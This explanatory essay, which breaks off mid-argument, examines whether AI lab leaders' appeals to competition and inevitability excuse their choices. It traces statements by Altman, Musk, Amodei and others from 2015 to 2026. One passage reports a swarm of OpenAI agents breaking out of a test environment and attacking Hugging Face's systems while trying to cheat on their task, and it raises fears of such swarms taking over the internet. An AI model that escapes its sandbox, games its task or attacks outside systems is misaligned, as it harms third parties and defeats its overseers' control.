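# Do competitive pressures excuse AI company leaders? The claim that the race is inevitable and the charge that it deflects responsibility

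## The companies, their race and the four claims at issue

A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several of the people who run them have warned since about 2015 that the technology could do enormous harm. They also say that competition, between firms and between countries, leaves them little freedom to stop building it, or even to build it slowly. Critics think this account excuses them too easily. The dispute is partly factual, about how much freedom competition leaves, and partly moral, about whether a lack of freedom would reduce anyone's blame.

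### The labs, their leaders and their owners

Companies that train models of this class are called frontier labs, and in December 2026 the term usually refers to five American companies. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Llama models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train large models. In August 2026, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates"), a Chinese profile of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, described them as deciding the technological order of the next decade.

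The five companies differ in strength. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google well ahead and says Grok and Llama matter little in the market. The two horses in his title are Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also described a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie on an independent index of capability. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Earlier that month, investors had reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

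Much of the money behind them comes from companies that also compete with them. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% when trading began, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia and Microsoft bought shares alongside the offering. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its models while selling models of their own. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

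Some of the same companies also back OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) interprets such stakes as big tech companies' hedges against their own AI work falling behind.

None of these investors controls either lab. At Anthropic, Amodei and six other people hold 50.1% of the votes through a company that owns a single special share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial business (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

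### What "frontier", "AGI" and "race" mean

The frontier is the level of the best models in the world at a given moment, so it rises as models improve. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin uses "pacing the frontier" to mean deliberately slowing the rate at which those best models improve. Work on the models would continue, but more slowly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived and, if not, how far off it is. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, and so did Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia.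 So talk in the labs has moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to recursive self-improvement, the process that might produce it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, define recursive self-improvement as the point where AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. They add that humans could then lose control of the pace of improvement.

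"Race" is a looser term. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, says the companies dislike the word in public, and lists what they race for: AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models, or merely the best test scores. Money links these goals, because more capital buys more computing power, which usually produces a better model, which attracts the customers and investors who pay for the next one. Pejic thinks that before the share sale, a single market slump would have been enough to make either Anthropic or OpenAI fall behind.

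There is also a race between countries. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman treat the commercial and national races separately. They write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, while governments have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They see commercial competition as partly good, and the executives' case does not depend on calling it bad.

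### Why the leaders call their own product dangerous

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that people could lose control of AI systems, that someone could use them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and that AI could seriously disrupt the economy. He writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make all three dangers more acute. He had in mind a case from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the task that OpenAI had set them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and more skill could take over the entire internet.

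Other senior people at the labs have been as blunt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios quotes both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable. That month, the heads of several rival labs called for a slower pace.

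Neither Altman nor Amodei concludes that the work should stop. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, within limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Amodei explains his reasons at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He believes that careful developers can build it safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues, citing competition, that a halt is infeasible.

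### A bad outcome that nobody chose

In a collective-action problem, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. The standard two-party example is the prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks the AI companies see their position as a version of it.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or press on. If one presses on while the other slows, the first takes the market and gets 3 points, its best outcome, while the other gets 0. If both slow down, each gets 2, because they keep their market shares and the world is safer. If both press on, each gets 1. A lab does better by pressing on whether its rival slows (3 instead of 2) or presses on (1 instead of 0), so both press on and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they slowed down. Neither can reach that outcome by acting alone, but an agreement that each side could trust would let them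 reach it.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) named this kind of trap after Moloch, by tradition a Canaanite god to whom people sacrificed children. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes under a pen name, published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". One of his examples is a factory owner who would like to pay his workers more but cannot, because his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would ruin him. Many of those rivals may be decent people in the same position. Those who give up some other value for a competitive edge prosper, and the rest copy them or go under. In the end everyone is roughly where they were before, but the value has been lost. He thought that picturing the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is.

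The factory owner example extends easily to AI companies. In this telling, the head of a lab who would like to improve safety is in the same position as a factory owner who would like to raise wages. By 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark was repeatedly using the word "Moloch" on Lex Fridman's podcast to discuss that year's call to slow AI development, as a listener noted in Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023). The idea can also change how people think about blame. One reader of Alexander wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that so much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one".

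Critics charge that AI company executives present their own decisions to raise money, train the next model and release it as the result of an impersonal force that nobody could resist. They say that identifiable people and firms made those decisions and could have decided otherwise, and that talk of an unstoppable race shifts the blame away from those who made them.

Critics often make the charge mockingly. When Altman said on 30 November that superintelligence needs limits, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, answered, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a man driving in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The driver offers to slow down a little,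 and Häggström replies that he has to stop the car. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

### Four claims that travel together

"Competition forces our hand" can mean at least four things, and speakers often pass from one to another within a paragraph.

The inevitability claim is that someone will build advanced AI no matter what any one person or firm decides. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" of this sort in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it.

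According to the replacement argument, it is acceptable for a firm to build a dangerous technology because someone worse would otherwise build it. Amodei comes close to this argument when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The futility claim is that a single firm achieves nothing, or does harm, by slowing down while its rivals continue. Axios reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own.

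The rival-nation claim, the last of the four, is that one country, usually the United States, cannot slow down because another, usually China, will not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

These claims are separate, and a person can hold one and reject the next. Someone can fully accept the futility claim, which is that a lab that slowed down alone would lose its customers, its best staff and then its influence, and that the frontier would advance without it. She can still deny that AGI is inevitable. No single firm could stop the work, but if only a handful can afford to train such models, a law or treaty that bound them all might stop it altogether, because they would no longer each have to choose alone like the prisoners in the dilemma.

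Conversely, someone may be sure that AGI will come eventually and still think that one leading lab could delay it by a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Inevitability also does not establish the replacement argument, because even if somebody else would build the technology, they might not be worse. Unlike the other three claims, which only predict what other firms or governments would do, the replacement argument concludes from such a prediction that the speaker is morally permitted to build the technology himself.

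The rival-nation claim and the futility claim concern different parties. If Chinese labs will continue whatever happens, the United States may have a reason not to halt all of its own labs, but it does not follow that one American lab out of five has to keep up with the other four. Even if China had no AI industry, Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete with each other.

Amodei combines some of these claims. He holds that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build AI first, a view similar to Bessent's. He also thinks some forms of slowing need coordination across the industry, and that some of that coordination needs government support. But without waiting for any rival to agree, he committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

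## What executives and investors said about competition, 2015 to early 2026

Altman made two of these four claims in one short email, more than six months before OpenAI existed.

### OpenAI's founders and the fear of Google, 2015 to 2019

Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. He also promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and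 OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

Altman moved quickly from saying that AI was inevitable to saying that someone other than Google should build it. The second claim follows only if Google would handle AI worse, and he gave no reason to think it would. A month later, on 24 June 2015, he emailed Musk a plan, which Internal Tech Emails reprints in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He proposed a mission "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The two men intended to be first before they had a lab, or any investors or customers who could press them to hurry.

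OpenAI's founders spoke more gently about competition in public than in private. When OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015, Fortune (2015) quoted their hope of building a leading lab that would put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests. Fortune contrasted the new nonprofit with Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, whose commercial interests guided their research. The same day, Altman privately warned Musk that DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought in 2014, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". He had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

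Musk also distrusted DeepMind's aims. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had earlier suggested naming the new lab "Freemind" to mark the contrast, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman were "a competitive safety thing", all about being safer than DeepMind.

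By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and some of them feared that Musk himself could gain sole control of AGI. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. But he said Musk's terms would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever Musk intended now. Sutskever also told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

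A founder who builds AGI to keep it out of the wrong hands has to show that he can be better trusted with it, and within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders could not agree on which of them should control it. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), the trial strengthened a public fear that money, power and personal rivalries drive the people in the race more than ideals do.

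Musk also cited rivalry with Google as a reason OpenAI needed more money. In January 2018 he told OpenAI's other leaders that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, agreed that OpenAI could not reach the scale to compete. He added that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, since Google could copy any advance at once. Musk left OpenAI's board the next month. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its chance of staying relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns. Its leaders said they needed many billions of dollars for computing and staff and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit.

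Altman has since described this step as forced. "We saw no alternative," he texted Musk in October 2022, and in May 2026 he testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The emails partly support this. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought donations could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Both sums were far short of the billions a year the founders needed, but they needed that much because they had decided to keep up with Google. A lab with a smaller aim would have needed less. The court did not decide whether the step was forced. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

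Microsoft, which supplied much of the money, also feared Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about how far behind Microsoft was. He had been "highly dismissive" of what was apparently DeepMind's work on the board game Go, and now thought that was a mistake, Fortune (2024) reported. He began to take things more seriously when he saw language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. In those passages, Scott worries about infrastructure and does not discuss who could be trusted with AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

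### New labs and a call to pause, 2021 to 2023

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 gave a different reason for entering. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, argued that some of the most serious dangers might arise only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with large models will be able to prove it. It concluded that safety research needs an institution that builds such models and puts safety first.

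This argument would apply even if every other lab were careful, so it differs somewhat from the replacement argument, but it still assumes that the frontier will advance anyway. The founders feared that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. They treated competition as a danger, because rapid progress might set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. They admitted that their own research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and called the trade-off difficult.

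Anthropic also gave an example of its own restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between that model and the best public ones had narrowed. So a young company with little revenue was able to hold back a strong model for months, but its decision to release depended on what rivals had already put on the market. This is how a race sets the pace even for a firm that would like to go slower. Anthropic also said that if safety proved close to unsolvable, it might put its efforts into "halting AI progress in the meantime".

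A month earlier, Nadella had talked about competition with relish. On the day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology inside, he said that the race in search "starts today", a line the interviewer quoted back to him in Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*. He told The Verge, a technology site, that he hoped Google would come out and dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (reported in Fortune, 2023). Google unveiled its own chatbot the same week. Nadella was claiming credit for forcing a competitor to act, rather than saying that competition had forced him. Later that year he attributed the challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

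Google's leaders did not accept that Microsoft was setting their pace. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. Sundar Pichai answered Nadella in a May 2024 Bloomberg interview by saying that one way to go wrong was "playing someone else's dance music".

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter that described an "out-of-control race". The letter, which Musk signed, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Because the pause would have applied to every lab, no signatory had to offer to stop alone.

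Elon Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 and explained his decision that evening on Twitter to two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." He would therefore "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant a very curious AI that cared about the truth. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* summarized this as joining those he could not beat. He told the legislators that Beijing would probably be open to an international framework, so China was not his reason for launching xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that two days later he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

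Musk registered a company under the name X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter calling for a pause appeared. He may have sincerely wanted a pause and prepared in case it failed, but he took the first step towards a new lab before it had failed. Someone who thinks a pause is unrealistic can still choose not to add another competitor.

### The cost of falling behind, 2024 and 2025

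In 2024 the largest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and their shareholders were asking why. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In a Bloomberg interview that month, Zuckerberg acknowledged that many companies might be building too much, but he thought each was acting rationally because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said on the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

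Both men feared missing a commercial prize, and neither suggested that a rival would do something terrible with AI. In this form, the argument from competition contains no moral claim. It explains why a company spends money, and it would equally explain why a company sells any other product.

Investors described the race in stronger terms. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast in August 2024 that Google co-founder Larry Page had often said inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Baker's account is hearsay and he has money in the sector, but it fits what Pichai and Zuckerberg said on the record. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued in a 2023 essay that China would not stop developing AI.

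In 2015 Altman had offered Musk a way to keep AI from Google, but in a Washington Post article in July 2024 the rivals he named were governments. He wrote that either a group of democracies led by the United States or authoritarian governments would control the future of AI. He wanted the United States to protect its labs' secrets, help set international rules, and build more power plants and data centres. His own company was one of those that would use the new data centres.

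In June 2025 Musk again described AI as inevitable, this time to an audience of young founders at a Y Combinator event. He said he had dragged his feet on AI for years because of its dangers, then concluded that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. He was stating a personal preference rather than a plan like the one he had given the two legislators, and he did not claim that his taking part would make the outcome safer.

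Amodei made a different argument on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily denied this and described a "race to the top" in which a careful firm's example leads its rivals to adopt safer practices. That is hard to reconcile with the futility claim, because if Anthropic's conduct can change what its rivals do, they will not all carry on exactly as before whatever it chooses. Anthropic also competed in the ordinary way. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Kantrowitz reminded Amodei that he had cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was then trying to buy, from Anthropic's best models.

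By the end of 2025, Anthropic was stating its founding bet in terms much closer to the replacement argument. In December, a forum user, kouteiheika, quoted a company text in which Anthropic reasoned that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it was better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Kouteiheika was unimpressed, pointing to Anthropic's military work, and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology to themselves.

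### The Davos exchange and "the trap", January 2026

Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026), in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the Forum's transcript, Beddoes said that the order of the race had changed in the past year and that OpenAI had declared a "code red". Hassabis replied that he had always expected Google DeepMind to return to the top, and credited its progress to startup-like intensity and ever faster releases. Later in the half-hour session, he said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, "but that would require some coordination".

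Amodei agreed about the pace. He expected AI that could outdo people at everything in perhaps one or two years, but said he would prefer the five to ten that Hassabis expected. When he asked aloud why they could not slow down to that timetable, Beddoes interrupted, "Well, you could just slow down." He replied that they could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and because an agreement to slow down together would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the only competition left would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

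When Beddoes raised the possibility of a company slowing down, Amodei answered about countries, moving from the futility claim to the rival-nation claim in one sentence. If the two men could settle the competition between their firms, then that competition was not what stopped them from slowing down, and whether they could do so depended on how close the Chinese labs were. Amodei did not say why the two firms could not have used whatever lead they already had over those labs to slow down.

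Later that month Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he wrote, that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. "If one company does not build it," he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast." He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the rewards are so large and nobody could enforce a deal.

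His argument leaves more room for choice than its opening suggests. With the words "nearly as fast," he conceded that one company's withdrawal would cause some delay. He also proposed that the United States and its allies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking machines, which would slow those countries by a few years. The democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, while a common legal framework governed the race among their own companies. At Davos he had said that AI had been inevitable since people first worked with fire, but that how people handled AI was not inevitable.

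He wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because trillions of dollars a year were at stake. "This is the trap," he wrote. AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain. Of everything executives wrote in this period, that sentence comes closest to what critics object to, because it attributes the lack of restraint to civilisation when the people who stand to make the trillions include the author and his investors. But he also asked more of companies in the essay, calling voluntary safety measures a "no-brainer" and urging firms to stay out of political alliances with the government. At least one penalty that was supposed to keep companies in line had not stopped Anthropic from growing. People had warned him that the company would suffer for opposing government policy on AI, he wrote, yet its valuation had grown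 more than sixfold in the year it did so.

Amodei's "trap" is close to what Scott Alexander called Moloch, though Amodei does not use that name. Altman used it on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023. He said that he was a little afraid of the incentives of capitalism, that nobody wakes up wanting to destroy the world, and that "we've got the Moloch problem". He added that people in the field knew about the problem and were discussing how to work together. But it is mainly commentators and researchers, such as Max Tegmark, who use the term. Executives usually talk about a race, rivals, or the risk of falling behind.

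### What changed, and how far the record can be trusted

| Date | Speaker and audience | Rival | What the speaker wanted | Reason to enter or to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman, in a private email to Musk | Google | A new nonprofit lab | Enter |
| December 2018 | Musk, in a private email to OpenAI's leaders | Google and DeepMind | Billions of dollars a year | Stay, but only with far more money |
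| March 2023 | Anthropic, to the public | Careless developers in general | Acceptance that a safety lab must build frontier models | Both |
| July 2023 | Musk, to two members of Congress and the public | Existing labs | Freedom to build a better AI | Enter |
| July 2024 | Pichai, to investors | Other large technology companies | Patience with heavy spending | Stay |
| July 2024 | Altman, to newspaper readers | Authoritarian governments | Government help with power, data centres and security | Stay |
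| January 2026 | Amodei, at Davos and in his essay | China and other autocracies | Chip controls, then common rules for companies | Stay |

Over the decade, the rivals that executives and investors named tended to get larger, from one company to careless developers and then to a foreign state. They also asked for more. A founder who fears Google needs donors and engineers, while one who fears China needs the government to restrict exports or speed up permits for power plants. Some leaders also asked for rules for everyone, which would bind their own companies too. Altman's 2015 promise to support all regulation required no sacrifice from him, because he had no AI company to regulate. Amodei was already running a very large AI company when he asked for common rules.

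Founders cited competition mainly as a reason to start a lab, while the heads of established labs cited it as a reason to stay in the race. It is harder to argue that founders were forced, because someone who never starts a lab loses nothing he already has, whereas an established lab that slows down may lose customers and staff. OpenAI's founders set out to beat DeepMind, some of their employees left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Each new lab added to the pressure on the rest, so these men created some of the pressure they describe in 2026.

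A public speech shows which reasons the speaker thought his audience would accept. A private email to a co-founder can show what the writer wanted when he did not expect outsiders to read it, though he may still be flattering a donor or recruiting a partner. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." Someone who read only the public statements would have thought OpenAI was more firmly committed to openness than it was.

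Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI correspondence public, though the lawyers on each side chose what to show the jury. No comparable record exists for Anthropic's founding or Zuckerberg's decisions at Meta. The early evidence therefore comes mostly from private correspondence about one lab, while the later evidence is mostly public statements about several. A shift from fear of Google to fear of China might partly reflect this change in sources, because people tend to name competitors in private and foreign governments in public.

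Some statements also don't fit the trend. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course, and Brockman agreed completely. Eight years later, Zuckerberg was still talking mostly about commercial position. Someone who chose different quotations could argue that the rivals never changed.

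Altman made the inevitability claim in a private email in 2015, Musk made it to legislators in 2023 and to young founders in 2025, and Amodei made it in a published essay in 2026. Yet they responded differently. Altman planned a nonprofit, Musk started a for-profit rival to it, and Amodei called for export controls and regulation, so the belief cannot by itself have determined what any of them did.

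## What it means to deflect responsibility

Critics say that talk of competition hides the leaders' choices and lets them escape blame they deserve. This charge has four parts, and it can fail at any of them.

### The charge, premise by premise

1. The leaders of the frontier labs had real alternatives to what they did.
2. They talk about their choices as if competition had forced them.
3. This talk lowers the blame that they accept, or that other people assign to them.
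4. Nothing about their situation warrants the lower blame.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, made most of this argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the race is the product of choices the companies made and "is not a law of nature". "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could," he added. "They can." He did not tell the council how they could slow down, and he advised it not to count on them to do so.

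*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) lists the standard conditions for moral responsibility as causal control, relevant knowledge and reasonable alternatives. The heads of the labs control what their companies train and release, and they know the dangers, which they have described in speeches. If competition reduces their responsibility, it does so mainly by taking away their reasonable alternatives.

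Several writers focus on how executives talk. Freese (2026), in *The Race Nobody Voted For*, thinks the argument has become circular: "we have to race because there is a race." She writes that technology "is not weather", because investment, ownership and regulation determine its speed. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, similarly write that people begin by guessing that AGI may arrive, then treat its arrival as given and fit every other policy around it, although policy could itself promote or prevent AGI. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue more broadly that the people who fund and build AI benefit from "decoys" that occupy the attention of scholars, policymakers and journalists, as well as critics.

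Critics are particularly suspicious of the word "Moloch." When Max Tegmark used it to explain competition between AI companies, Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, objected that he had turned to folklore when he could have talked about capitalism. *Mediations on Moloch in the AI Rat Race* illustrates what worries such critics when it describes a system in which "there is actually nobody at the wheel." That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a chief executive runs each company in it.

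In a 2025 forum debate about AI risk, one participant argued that people morally judge other people, not forces such as the "Moloch" of runaway competition or bad outcomes in game theory. He thought that those who believe the labs endanger everyone should stigmatise the people who lead, fund and staff them, and that nobody would take warnings about the labs seriously otherwise. Others replied that someone can do gravely wrong work without being an evil person. The charge of deflection concerns whether people answer for their choices, whatever their character, so it does not depend on which side was right.

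There is little evidence that calling the race inevitable lowers blame. In an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*) quotes Jacob Coxon, who described near resignation among his former colleagues at Anthropic. Coxon said that "people have accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This is one man's impression, and it concerns how staff judge themselves. The public may react differently. People mocked Altman and Amodei when they called for a slower pace, so a leader who complains about the race can also attract more blame.

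AI company leaders do not always speak as if they had no choice. Bengio notes that Altman told the Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us," but complains that the heads of the big labs do not act as if they believe it. When leaders acknowledge a choice, critics have to base the charge of deflecting responsibility on their conduct.

### Denial, justification and excuse

A person accused of wrongdoing can deny that he did the act or that it caused the harm. If he admits the act, he can still justify it or excuse it, a distinction the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew in his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses". Someone who justifies an act says that it was right, or at least permissible. In Austin's words, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad". Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but does not accept full responsibility for it. In Austin's example,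 a man who has dropped a tea tray is justifying himself if he says that an emotional storm was about to break out, and making an excuse if he says that there was a wasp. Austin thought that few excuses clear a person completely and that the average one only lessens the blame.

An executive who says that AGI is inevitable admits that he is building it, but his claim is mostly a denial that the world would be much different if he weren't. Even if he is right, that does not show that building it is permissible. Someone who takes a television from a shop that a crowd is already looting commits theft even if the owner would have lost just as much without him.

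The replacement argument is a justification, because the executive claims he was right to build AI when someone worse was ready to build it. He therefore remains fully responsible. If his model later does great harm, he cannot say he had no choice, because he has already claimed that he chose well.

The rival-nation claim is usually a justification too, and *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that what it must establish depends on whose interests count. If countries may do whatever serves their own interests, self-interest is enough to defend a race. But if everyone's interests count, whatever their nationality, a country should race only if its victory would be much better for the world, and the claim that China will not stop does not show that by itself.

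The futility claim can be either a justification or an excuse. An executive may mean that slowing down alone would do no good, so he does nothing wrong by continuing. Or he may mean that his lab ought to slow down but cannot bear the losses. Austin noticed the same ambiguity in pleas of provocation, where "he provoked me" can mean that I was entitled to hit back or that I lost control.

Each defence commits an executive to something different. If he thinks he did right, he owes the public his reasons, including why he thinks his rivals are worse. If he thinks he did wrong under pressure, he should want the pressure removed and help remove it. He may argue both, as lawyers often do, saying that building AI was right and that, even if it wasn't, his rivals left him little choice. But he must then meet the obligations of at least one defence, and he cannot answer every doubt about his reasons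 by pointing to the pressure.

### Duress and prior fault

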